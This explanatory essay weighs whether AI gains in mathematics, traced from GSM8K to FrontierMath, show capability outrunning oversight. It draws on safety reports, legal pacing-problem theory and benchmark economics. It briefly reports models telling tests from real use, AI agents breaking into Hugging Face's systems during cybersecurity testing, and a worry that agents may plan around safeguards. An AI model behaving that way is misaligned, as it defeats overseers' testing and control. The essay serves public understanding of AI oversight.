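# Whether AI progress in mathematics shows that capability is outrunning human oversight

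## The claim that capability is outrunning oversight

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, were for years worse at mathematics than at most other tasks. Around 2021 the best of them failed many word problems that schoolchildren solve. By July 2025 models from two companies had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading world contest for secondary-school students, and in 2026 developers claimed proofs of research problems that mathematicians had left open. Many researchers, officials and company heads conclude from this record, and from similar gains in programming and science, that AI systems gain abilities faster than people can learn to check their work, test them and govern the companies that build them.

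The argument concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Oversight* means people's ability to check what AI systems produce, test the models and govern the developers. The *oversight lag* is the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of adequate means to oversee it. Some lag is normal with any new technology, but a lag of constant length can cause more trouble if models start to change faster. If a regulator always takes three years to write a rule, and models change more in three years than they used to, each new rule fits the models in use less well than the last one.

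### The advocates' own words

The most widely backed statement of the claim is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026. The series grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. The report recommends no policies, and its stated aim is to help policymakers with what it calls the *evidence dilemma*, which arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly while good evidence about the dangers takes much longer to gather. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

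Companies face the same dilemma when they release a model. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because the models had abilities that might help someone make biological or other weapons. The companies could neither prove that the models posed this risk nor rule it out.

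Bengio and colleagues contrast the best systems, which improve "significantly month-to-month", with major laws, which usually take years to get from a first draft into force. They have also had trouble keeping their own reports current. The first came out in January 2025, and they issued an interim update before the second was ready because the field was advancing "far too fast for a single annual report". The 2026 edition covers research published before December 2025, so it was already about two months behind when it appeared.

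Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) makes the complaint about legislatures more sharply, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the several years that Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He thinks governments are usually right not to use their grave powers hastily, but he worries that even the policymakers who have begun to act are at least a year behind.

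Amodei himself argued for waiting. In 2023 and 2024 he thought future models might help people make biological weapons, but didn't know exactly what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. He feared that a law written then would create pointless compliance work and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By mid-2026 he judged that the risks had arrived, chiefly because Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, had shown the danger to cybersecurity. He now asks for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, modeled on US aircraft certification.

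Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the technology he describes. When he calls AI models tools of "national strategic consequence", he is also advertising his own company's models. Testing rules can also burden small competitors more than a large firm, though the rules he proposes would bind Anthropic too. His commercial interest matters more when he writes about the capabilities of models that his company builds and largely tests itself than when he writes about the speed of Congress, which anyone can check.

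British officials have no model to sell, though warning that AI could outrun oversight also helps justify their own work. Jade Leung is chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models in Britain. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she says she is kept up at night by "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions like governments". In November 2026 the institute's directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that unless something changes, the capabilities of AI systems could grow faster than people's "ability to oversee and control them" (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read that sentence to a parliamentary committee, including the directors' admission that they "remain highly uncertain"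 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). According to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026), the directors also conceded that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and that many of their figures came from the developers' internal estimates.

Bengio and colleagues describe an existing mismatch between timescales of months and years. De Zoete and Burnikell tentatively forecast that capability could pull ahead of control, so a reader can accept the description of the mismatch and still doubt this forecast.

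Governments disagree about how to respond. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, more than 20 countries signed an open letter saying that AI must remain under human control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. President Trump told the same Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI.

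### The argument in four steps

None of these writers lays out the reasoning link by link with mathematics at the start of it. Assembled from their statements and from the wider debate, it runs like this:

1. The mathematical capability of frontier models has risen very fast.
2. That rise indicates gains in capabilities that matter for safety, such as finding flaws in software or carrying out scientific research.
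3. Oversight moves at a speed set by people and procedures, which do not speed up when the models do.
4. Failures during the lag can be grave or hard to undo.

Researchers support the first step mostly with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark is *saturated*, and researchers can no longer use it to tell those models apart. Quick saturation is a sign of quick progress on that kind of problem, but it also leaves researchers with no way to measure further progress until someone writes a harder benchmark.

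The argument depends more on the inference from mathematics to other abilities (step 2), which has less direct support. The worry is that one training method has raised scores in several fields together. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to train models to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Scores in mathematics, science and programming all rose after developers adopted this method. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that the coding ability that makes software developers more productive can also be used to find security flaws, whether to patch them or to exploit them. Someone who rejects the inference from mathematics may still believe that capability is outrunning oversight because of other evidence, such as cyberattacks, but can no longer cite the mathematics scores as a reason.

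Slow procedure (step 3) affects what rules contain as well as when they arrive. Some regulatory schemes use the amount of computing that went into training a model to decide whether it needs extra care. Developers then found that they could improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it is used. A model can become more capable this way without crossing the training threshold, so such thresholds may become less effective, as Bengio and colleagues note.

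People tolerate a lag in the oversight of most products and repair the damage afterwards, so the argument needs a reason to think AI is different (step 4). One reason, from Bengio and colleagues, is that developers cannot recall a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) once they have published them. They also observe that a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of these sectors at once.

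In July 2026 advocates got an actual case to cite. AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a computer with little human direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. A United Nations scientific panel examined the breach, and Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports its conclusions. People eventually stopped the attack, but the panel did not take this as assurance that people can reliably control such agents. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so its agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is not independent confirmation. The panel also wrote that the problem "is not only a question of speed". Nobody yet knows whether safeguards designed today will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. If they won't, extra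 time helps only if researchers use it to find different safeguards.

Critics dispute different steps of the argument. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers doubt the rise in step 1 will continue, because they expect current training methods to plateau or data and energy to run short. Others question step 2, because most evidence on the new reasoning techniques still comes from mathematics and programming. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the 2026 report, mainly dispute step 4. They argue that organisations adopt powerful tools slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives institutions time to adapt.

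### Three levels of oversight

People oversee AI at three levels, and the work at each takes a different amount of time, so a single figure for the oversight lag would hide those differences.

The most familiar level is checking outputs. A shopkeeper does this by redoing the sums after a chatbot works out the month's sales tax. The check takes minutes if the shopkeeper could have done the sums unaided. It becomes much harder when the work is beyond the checker or there is too much of it. According to Inc. Russia, de Zoete and Burnikell worry that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to hand the reviewing to other AI systems, and the errors that slip through may affect the next generation of models.

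Testing an AI model before release resembles crash-testing a new car before it goes on sale. The main difficulty for AI is the *evaluation gap*, which means that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

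Tests also take time to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest test of an AI model's ability to carry out a cyberattack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it, one of them in just over five hours. The building and solving times measure different things, and the network had no human defenders. But because the models solved the test, it could not show how much further they could have gone, and the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

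The third level of oversight is governing developers, much as a food inspector can close a restaurant's kitchen. The tools are laws, duties to report incidents, and the power to stop a release. Oversight at this level can lag by years when a legislature has to act. Companies can change their own rules sooner, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary.

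Burnham's proposals of November 2026 touch on all three levels. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that independent experts check how developers manage risk, and that developers report incidents quickly. Progress on one of these may not help with another. For example, better proof-checking software does not make a parliament act faster, and a strict law is of little use if nobody has a test that reveals the danger.

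### Why mathematics became the yardstick

Amodei mentions mathematics only in a list of fields where AI has advanced, and the British warnings of late 2026 concern cyberattacks and AI systems that build their successors. Mathematics features in the debate because progress in it is easy to measure. Many of its problems have one clear answer, so a program can mark thousands of attempts without a human judge, which is not possible for legal opinions or business plans.

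Mathematics problems range in difficulty too, from school exercises through contests to FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems take experts hours or days. When models master one level, researchers can move to the next. People have also taken some of the same tests. When models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six olympiad problems in July 2025, under what Bengio and colleagues call "competition-like conditions", anyone could compare the result with those of the students who competed that year.

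Automatic checking also makes mathematics an unusual field, because a program that can mark an answer can also reward it in training. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues found striking gains in the domains where "answers can be easily verified". Progress in mathematics may therefore be faster than progress elsewhere, but its results should also be easier to check. If people cannot keep up with machine-made mathematics, they are probably further behind in fields where programs cannot check the answers, but keeping up in mathematics would be only weak evidence that they can keep up in those fields.

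## The theoretical case that oversight falls behind

Fast progress alone doesn't prove that oversight must fall behind. Computer chips doubled in power every couple of years for decades without much worry that people would lose control of them. Legal scholars, political theorists and economists have proposed reasons why rule-making, checking and testing might not keep up with AI, and another reason follows from simple arithmetic. Each reason depends on assumptions that hold only in some cases.

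### Laws that take longer than the technology

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a problem of timing. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify interfering. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder because other things come to depend on the technology. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes his description of the technology as by then part of "the whole economics and social fabric".

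Allenby (2011) thinks it is probably impossible to forecast the effects of a technology like the railways before people adopt it. He recounts that the United States had loosely connected local economies before the railways and national monopolies after them, and that lawmakers eventually had to respond to monopolies nobody had predicted.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the dilemma depends on people usually using a technology before they learn of its harms. A developer that tests a model before release is trying to reverse that order, and learns something about the harms while the model is still easy to change. Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless, and Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct. Publishing a model's weights is a poor choice by that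 standard, because the developer can't recall them.

Gary Marchant of Arizona State University argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no rules at all. Legal scholars call this gap the *pacing problem*.

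Marchant explains why each institution is slow. Legislatures rarely take up a subject, often do so after a disaster, and may not come back to it for decades. US agencies have to complete more and more analysis before a rule can survive a court challenge. Judges follow precedent, and a single case can take years. When an appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct in 2001, some of that conduct was six years old, which the judges complained "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". His most striking example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't update the law until 1996.

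The more a technology changes while officials write a rule for it, the more out of date the rule will be when it takes effect. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, and that a rule takes T months to go from first draft into force. The measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in that time. If the rule takes three years, the measure grows about 35-fold with a doubling time of seven months, and 512-fold with a doubling time of four months. Researchers have reported doubling times close to both values for the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

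The choice of measure matters a great deal, as two of Marchant's examples of rapid change show. Worldwide patent applications grew by an average of 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, a rate that doubles them in about 15 years. Computing power doubled every 18 to 24 months on the revised version of Moore's Law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that engineers keep fitting more transistors on a chip. Both grew exponentially, but a three-year rule would keep up with either much better than with a measure that doubles every four months.

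| Measure and its doubling time | Growth during a one-year rule | Growth during a three-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications, about 15 years | 1.05-fold | 1.15-fold |
| Computing power, 24 months | 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| AI capability measure, 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| AI capability measure, 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold |

None of these factors measures risk. If a model has a time horizon of one hour when drafting begins, 512-fold growth takes it to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The model can then do much more, but it isn't 512 times as dangerous. An attack on a company's network might need only a few hours of skilled work, in which case most of the growth would add little to that danger. Another danger might appear only when models can handle tasks that take a year.

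Growth may also slow. If the doubling time is four months for the first year and eight months for the next two, the measure doubles six times and grows 64-fold instead of 512-fold. Nobody can know the doubling time in advance, and a small error in it compounds over three years.

Even at these rates, each new rule fits the technology worse than the last only if the technology speeds up or rule-making slows. Marchant claims both are happening, but he acknowledges that scholars dispute how much agency rule-making has slowed and why.

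The calculation matters most for rules that name a level of capability, and lawmakers can often avoid naming one. Marchant gives the example of a 1990 law in which Congress set graduated requirements for states with polluted air and tied them to the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense. Congress could have avoided this by referring to whatever limit was current.

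A duty to report serious incidents is less likely to become outdated, because it applies to both weak and strong models. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) gives the example of British online safety proposals to regulate companies' procedures and policies instead of particular kinds of content. Someone must still be able to tell whether the procedures work. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) summarises a chapter in which Ruth Carter and Marchant warn that broad principles can leave companies unsure what the law requires, and that regulators need more information and cooperation from companies to enforce them.

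A rule can also fail because it covers the wrong kind of product. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in 2021 covered systems built for specific purposes and didn't define general-purpose AI. Negotiators had to address models like ChatGPT late in the process. One remedy was to let the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses without passing a new law. If that cut the wait for a change from three years to one, a quantity that doubles every four months would grow 8-fold during the wait instead of 512-fold. The drawback is that elected representatives no longer have to approve each change, though the European Parliament and the member states' Council can still object.

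Marchant doesn't think law should always keep up with technology. He wrote in 2011 that regulating nanotechnology would probably be premature, because nobody knew its direction or its risks. He notes that slow-changing law gives people stability. He also notes that courts sometimes act too early, as when juries had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before scientists had gathered enough data. He expects attempts to slow technology to fail, so his remedies mostly make the law change faster or force lawmakers to review it. A sunset clause, for instance, makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

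In his introduction to Marchant and colleagues, Andrew Askland considers a more relaxed policy, in which lawmakers ignore a technology until it is nearly ready for sale. He rejects it partly for Collingridge's reason, that by then other products and businesses may depend on one design, which would make it hard for lawmakers to require a better one.

### More work than people can check

Even if AI models never improve, the people who check their output will fall behind if it arrives faster than they can check it. A mathematics journal that receives 100 machine-written proofs a week and can check 40 adds 60 to its backlog each week. After a year the backlog is 3,120 proofs, and if the journal checks them in order of arrival, a new proof will wait 78 weeks.

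The same arithmetic shows how much help reviewers need. Suppose one reviewer works a 40-hour week and spends an hour on each proof. To keep up with 100 proofs a week, the reviewer must cut the time per proof to 24 minutes, so an AI assistant has to take over at least 60% of the work. If it takes over half, the reviewer checks 80 proofs a week and the backlog still grows, but by only 20 a week. If it takes over three-quarters, the reviewer can check 160 a week, and the original backlog disappears in a year.

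But the people who write proofs can use AI too. If AI doubles both the number of proofs submitted and the number the reviewer can check, the journal receives 200 a week and checks 80, so the backlog grows by 120 a week, twice as fast as before. Assistance helps only if it speeds up checking more than writing. This could happen in mathematics if proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, take over most of the checking. AI could also speed up checking by missing errors, in which case c would rise and the journal would be worse off.

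The weakest assumption in this calculation is that somebody has to check every item. Checking a sample can be enough, as when a shop receives 100 crates of apples and opens a few. Journals already reject many papers after a quick look, and nobody is harmed if a correct but boring proof is never checked. An editor can also limit each author to a few submissions, which lowers *a* even if checking doesn't improve.

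Sampling works when people need to know how common errors are. If 5 of the 100 proofs are wrong and the journal checks 40 at random, it will find two of the wrong ones on average, which gives a rough idea of the error rate, and the other three will get through. That may be tolerable if nobody uses those proofs, but it is much less so if other mathematicians build on one of them, or if the unchecked items are actions by an AI agent with access to a hospital's computers, where a single bad action could kill someone. How serious the backlog is therefore depends more on the harm an unchecked error can do than on the number of items waiting.

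### Overseers who cannot follow what they oversee

Hiring more reviewers doesn't help if none of them can understand the work. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern think at roughly the same level. He calls this assumption *cognitive comparability*. Theorists never had to examine it, he says, because it has always held, but AI may break it. He points out that John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the reasons for political decisions, and that Philip Pettit wanted them to be able to contest power. People can do neither unless they can make sense of what the powerful are doing.

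He developed the argument for an imagined case in which people give a superintelligent AI system a limited role in government. He set six conditions for acceptable authority, such as accountability and the ability to shut the system down, and judged that four would fail for structural reasons. He thinks better institutions could fix two of those failures, but he sees no institutional fix for the other two, which are that citizens can't follow the system's reasons and can't contest its power.

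Today's models are not superintelligent rulers, so *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the same conditions to six other arrangements. Five are for overseeing present-day AI, and the sixth is a nuclear-inspection model used as an analogy. COMPAS, a statistical tool that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, is one of the simpler cases. Defendants can't inspect its formula because it is a trade secret. A court order to disclose it would solve that problem, since anyone with statistical training could then assess it. Disclosure helps less with a frontier model, which may behave differently when tested. Rost notes that even access to the model's weights and training records doesn't settle the matter.

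Rost's ratings give only mixed support to the idea that the capability gap weakens accountability. COMPAS is the least capable system in the set, predicting little better than untrained volunteers, but he rates its accountability as strained. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical AI that is somewhat more capable, and he rates accountability there as strong. The FDA has public evidence reviews, reports of harm and the power to recall products. At these modest levels of capability, a well-designed institution seems to matter at least as much as the gap. Rost says he can't separate the two causes. He was also the only person to rate the cases, and both papers are his, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

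People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Rost discusses a version of this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people need to know the authority's track record but don't have to understand its reasoning. Rost answers that they must still be able to judge the record for themselves. A farmer can check a weather model's forecasts against the rain without understanding the model, but a 30-year economic plan is harder to judge because the results arrive late and nobody sees what another plan would have done.

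The reply is stronger in mathematics, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would succeed at the 23rd attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The advantage grows with the size of the number. An ordinary computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits each almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets it recover them from the product in a practical amount of time.

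Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, without knowing how the machine found them or whether it was trying to mislead anyone. Overseers who are much less capable than an AI system can therefore still check some of its work with complete confidence, which is an exception to Rost's claim.

Many safety questions are harder to check. Suppose the machine reports instead that 8,053 has no factors except itself and 1. This is true, but the checker has no factors to multiply. Someone who has only the claim and uses the same method must divide by all 24 primes up to 89. Similarly, a working attack makes it easy to confirm that a program has a security flaw, but confirming that it has none is much harder. "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" is also a claim that something is absent. Mathematicians have invented short certificates that prove a number is prime, but nobody has an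 equivalent for the safety of a language model.

Checking is also hard when the solution is a long argument. A reader of a 200-page proof has to follow every step, because one wrong step can invalidate the proof. A proof assistant can check the steps if someone first writes the proof in a formal language. Other tasks, such as writing a research plan, have no agreed test of success, and a person who can't write a good plan may not recognise one either. For such tasks, researchers have proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, hoping the judge will more easily spot an error once an opponent points to it.

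Overseers who can no longer follow a system's work may still be able to check much of it, especially when the answer comes with evidence that anyone can verify.

### Tests that lose their value

Overseers who can't inspect a model's reasoning usually fall back on test scores, which tell them less once a benchmark is saturated. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, wrote an economic model of how this happens. In the model every AI system has a true quality, q, that nobody can observe. People see only its score on a benchmark, s, which (in simplified notation) is

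s = q + b + e/B

Here e is random error and b is systematic bias, which can arise when a developer trains the model on the test questions. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions distinguish the best models from one another. Random error is divided by B, so its variance is divided by B² and quadruples if validity falls by half.

Validity depends on how difficult the questions are relative to the ability of the best models. Esposito and Zhang assume that a question is most informative when the two match. A question so easy that every model solves it, or so hard that none does, can't distinguish a good model from a better one. They also assume that a question becomes less informative if it has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to its format.

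A test becomes less useful as models improve beyond its level. For example, a test might have three questions, with difficulties 2, 3 and 4, none of them leaked. A question counts 1 if its difficulty equals the ability of the best models, ½ if it is one step away, and 0 if it is further away. When the best models are at level 3, the test's validity is ½ + 1 + ½ = 2. When they reach level 5, only the hardest question still counts, so validity falls to ½ and random error becomes four times as large. If that error was typically one point before, it is now four points, and a two-point lead that used to be meaningful now means very little.

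Esposito and Zhang see this pattern in real benchmarks. Researchers designed SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, to replace an easier set, and AI models passed the human level on it within 18 months. In the model, the cost of writing a replacement question rises faster and faster as the question gets harder, because few people can write problems that the best AI models fail. Private companies also spend too little on good tests, since the company that pays for a test shares the benefit with everyone else.

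Most of these results follow directly from the model's assumptions. Its first proposition, that a benchmark becomes less precise if its validity declines, is true because of how the formula defines validity. Whether validity does decline depends on the benchmark. If the three questions had difficulties of 4, 5 and 6, validity would rise from ½ to 2 as the best models went from level 3 to level 5. A very hard benchmark is nearly useless at first, becomes useful as models approach its level, and loses its usefulness only afterwards. Researchers can therefore prepare tests years ahead if they can guess roughly how difficult to make them.

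The model also treats quality as a single number, although an AI system can be excellent at algebra and poor at geometry. It accounts for the information lost when a benchmark saturates, but it represents that loss as larger random errors, which would spread the scores out. On a real saturated benchmark, the scores bunch together near the top.

The assumption that matters most for oversight is that harder questions cost more to write, because testing would then get steadily more expensive as models improved. Esposito and Zhang support it with data from micro1, a labour platform, on more than a thousand credentialed professionals, and report that experts command a premium for work that depends on judgement. This shows that expert judgement is expensive, but not how quickly the cost rises as questions get harder, and AI systems might lower that cost by helping to write them. Mathematicians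 also have a large stock of unsolved problems that nobody needs to be paid to write, though marking the answers is expensive unless a correct answer is easy to recognise, as it is in factoring.

Esposito and Zhang recommend that test-makers keep their questions secret and replace them regularly, but publish their procedures for writing and scoring them. Publishing the questions would let outsiders examine them, but it would let developers train models on them too.

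## Mathematics benchmark scores from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the best language models scored below 10% on high-school competition problems. In September 2026 a model scored 97.6% on problems that can take specialist mathematicians days. Researchers tracked this rise on increasingly difficult benchmarks, and the scores are the main evidence for the first step of the argument.

Most of these benchmarks use *final-answer grading*, in which a program checks only a model's final number or expression. Olympiad markers use *proof grading*, in which they read the whole argument. Final-answer grading does not catch faulty reasoning when the model still reaches the correct answer.

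### School problems and timed contests

GSM8K, the easiest benchmark in the series, has about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets six. The researchers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. When OpenAI gave some of the problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, they scored 60% and the company's best system scored 55%. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, remembers "jumping up and down" at such results, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

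GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, according to Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. The benchmark was close to saturation within a year and a half of its release. The unofficial leaderboard CodeSOTA lists a top score of 99.7% in April 2026, for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and 99.2% for GPT-5, a gap of about seven of the test's 1,319 questions. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of their problems contain serious errors, which could be as many as 26 questions in the test, so the order of the top models means very little.

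The MATH benchmark is a few months older than GSM8K but much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. An easy one asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven, because there is one pair with two yellows and six pairs with different colours. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one and accepts equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2.

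The first models tested on the benchmark scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One of them, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 90% and lost marks only for arithmetic errors. Skuse describes 40% as the score of an average doctoral student in computer science, but it comes from one student, who didn't like mathematics. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% in 2024, about three and a half years after the benchmark appeared. That is higher than the medallist's score, but the medallist attempted only 20 problems under time pressure, so the comparison is weak evidence that o1 is the better mathematician.

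Some of the hardest MATH problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which the Mathematical Association of America sets for students who do well in an earlier round. The exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it is easy to mark. The first problem of 2025 asked for the sum of all number bases *b* greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, 17 means *b* + 7 and 97 means 9*b* + 7. *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7 only if it also divides 56, so the bases are 21 and 49, and the answer is 70.

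The AIME has new problems every year, so researchers can test models on questions that did not exist when the models were trained. The research organisation Epoch AI rates AIME problems from 2 to 6 on a ten-point scale, where 1 is an easy word problem and 10 is the hardest high-school contest problem ever set. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* (2025) reports that in mid-2024 models could solve only the easiest problems of this kind.

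Epoch AI, using data from the testing project MathArena, reports that by late 2025 the best public models scored above 95% on the first 13 problems of the exam. GPT-5 had the top score on the last two, 69%. A model with 95% on the first 13 and 69% on the last two would score about 92% overall. GPT-5 solved each of the hardest problems at least once in four attempts, so it was able to solve them but did not do so reliably.

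### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires proofs, so a program can't mark answers by comparing numbers. Contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025, 641 students from 112 countries took part and about 10% of them reached a gold-medal score, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*.

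In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They received full marks on all four, for a total of 28 points, a silver-medal score. People first translated the problems by hand into a formal language the systems could use. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took up to three days on the others, far more time than students get. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the olympiad's scoring rules.

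A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and earned 35 of 42 points. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the time limit. The olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and the olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions. The organisers could not check how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

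Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this result revealed little about progress, mostly because of bad luck with the problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale that goes up to 50. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. An IMO normally has two hard problems, but this one had only the unsolved problem, which was one of three since 2000 to receive the top rating.

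The models therefore had no chance to show whether they could solve a problem of intermediate difficulty. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad in May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before, so the five problems rated 25 or below required no new ability. Epoch thought most of the five could be solved by trying the obvious approach. The function problem rated 25, for example, becomes easy once the solver substitutes prime numbers into it.

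The problem that no model solved was to find the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles needed to cover a board of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles, but a better arrangement takes 2,112. Contestants had to find this number and prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, and no model found the number.

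Epoch did credit the models with reliability. Each had a single submission, and neither left a logical gap in the five proofs. Reliability matters in proof grading because a model has to judge for itself whether its argument is sound.

The argument is convincing about how much the IMO added to what people knew in July 2025, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that progress was fast, because much of the earlier evidence was only a few months old. No model did well at first on the US olympiad in March 2025. If the IMO held few surprises in July, that was partly because the models had improved so much since March. The ratings are also one coach's judgement, as Epoch acknowledges.

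A later test supports Epoch AI's view that harder problems remained out of reach in 2025. Epoch gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at each of two hard problems from the 2024 IMO, and the model failed every time. The public version scored 61% on the 2025 IMO problems, while the version that won gold scored 83%, so the test may understate what the best model could do.

AI companies have claimed perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. The organisers' markers confirmed Google DeepMind's 2025 score, and the 2026 claims deserve as much trust only if the markers confirm them too.

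### FrontierMath and its correction

By 2024 researchers needed a test that the best models could not pass. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and released it on 7 November 2024, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its first 300 problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory problems that a new doctoral student might meet. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them.

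Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private. One of the public ones is to count the solutions of *x*³*y* + *y*³*z* + *z*³*x* = 0 in a finite number system with 5¹⁸ elements, leaving out the solution in which all three variables are zero and treating solutions that differ only by a scale factor as the same. The answer is 3,814,708,984,376. A model can write and run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. To compare models with people, Epoch held a competition in 2025 in which eight teams, with about 40 people in total, attempted a sample of 23 problems. The teams solved about 19% of the problems on average and about 35% between them.

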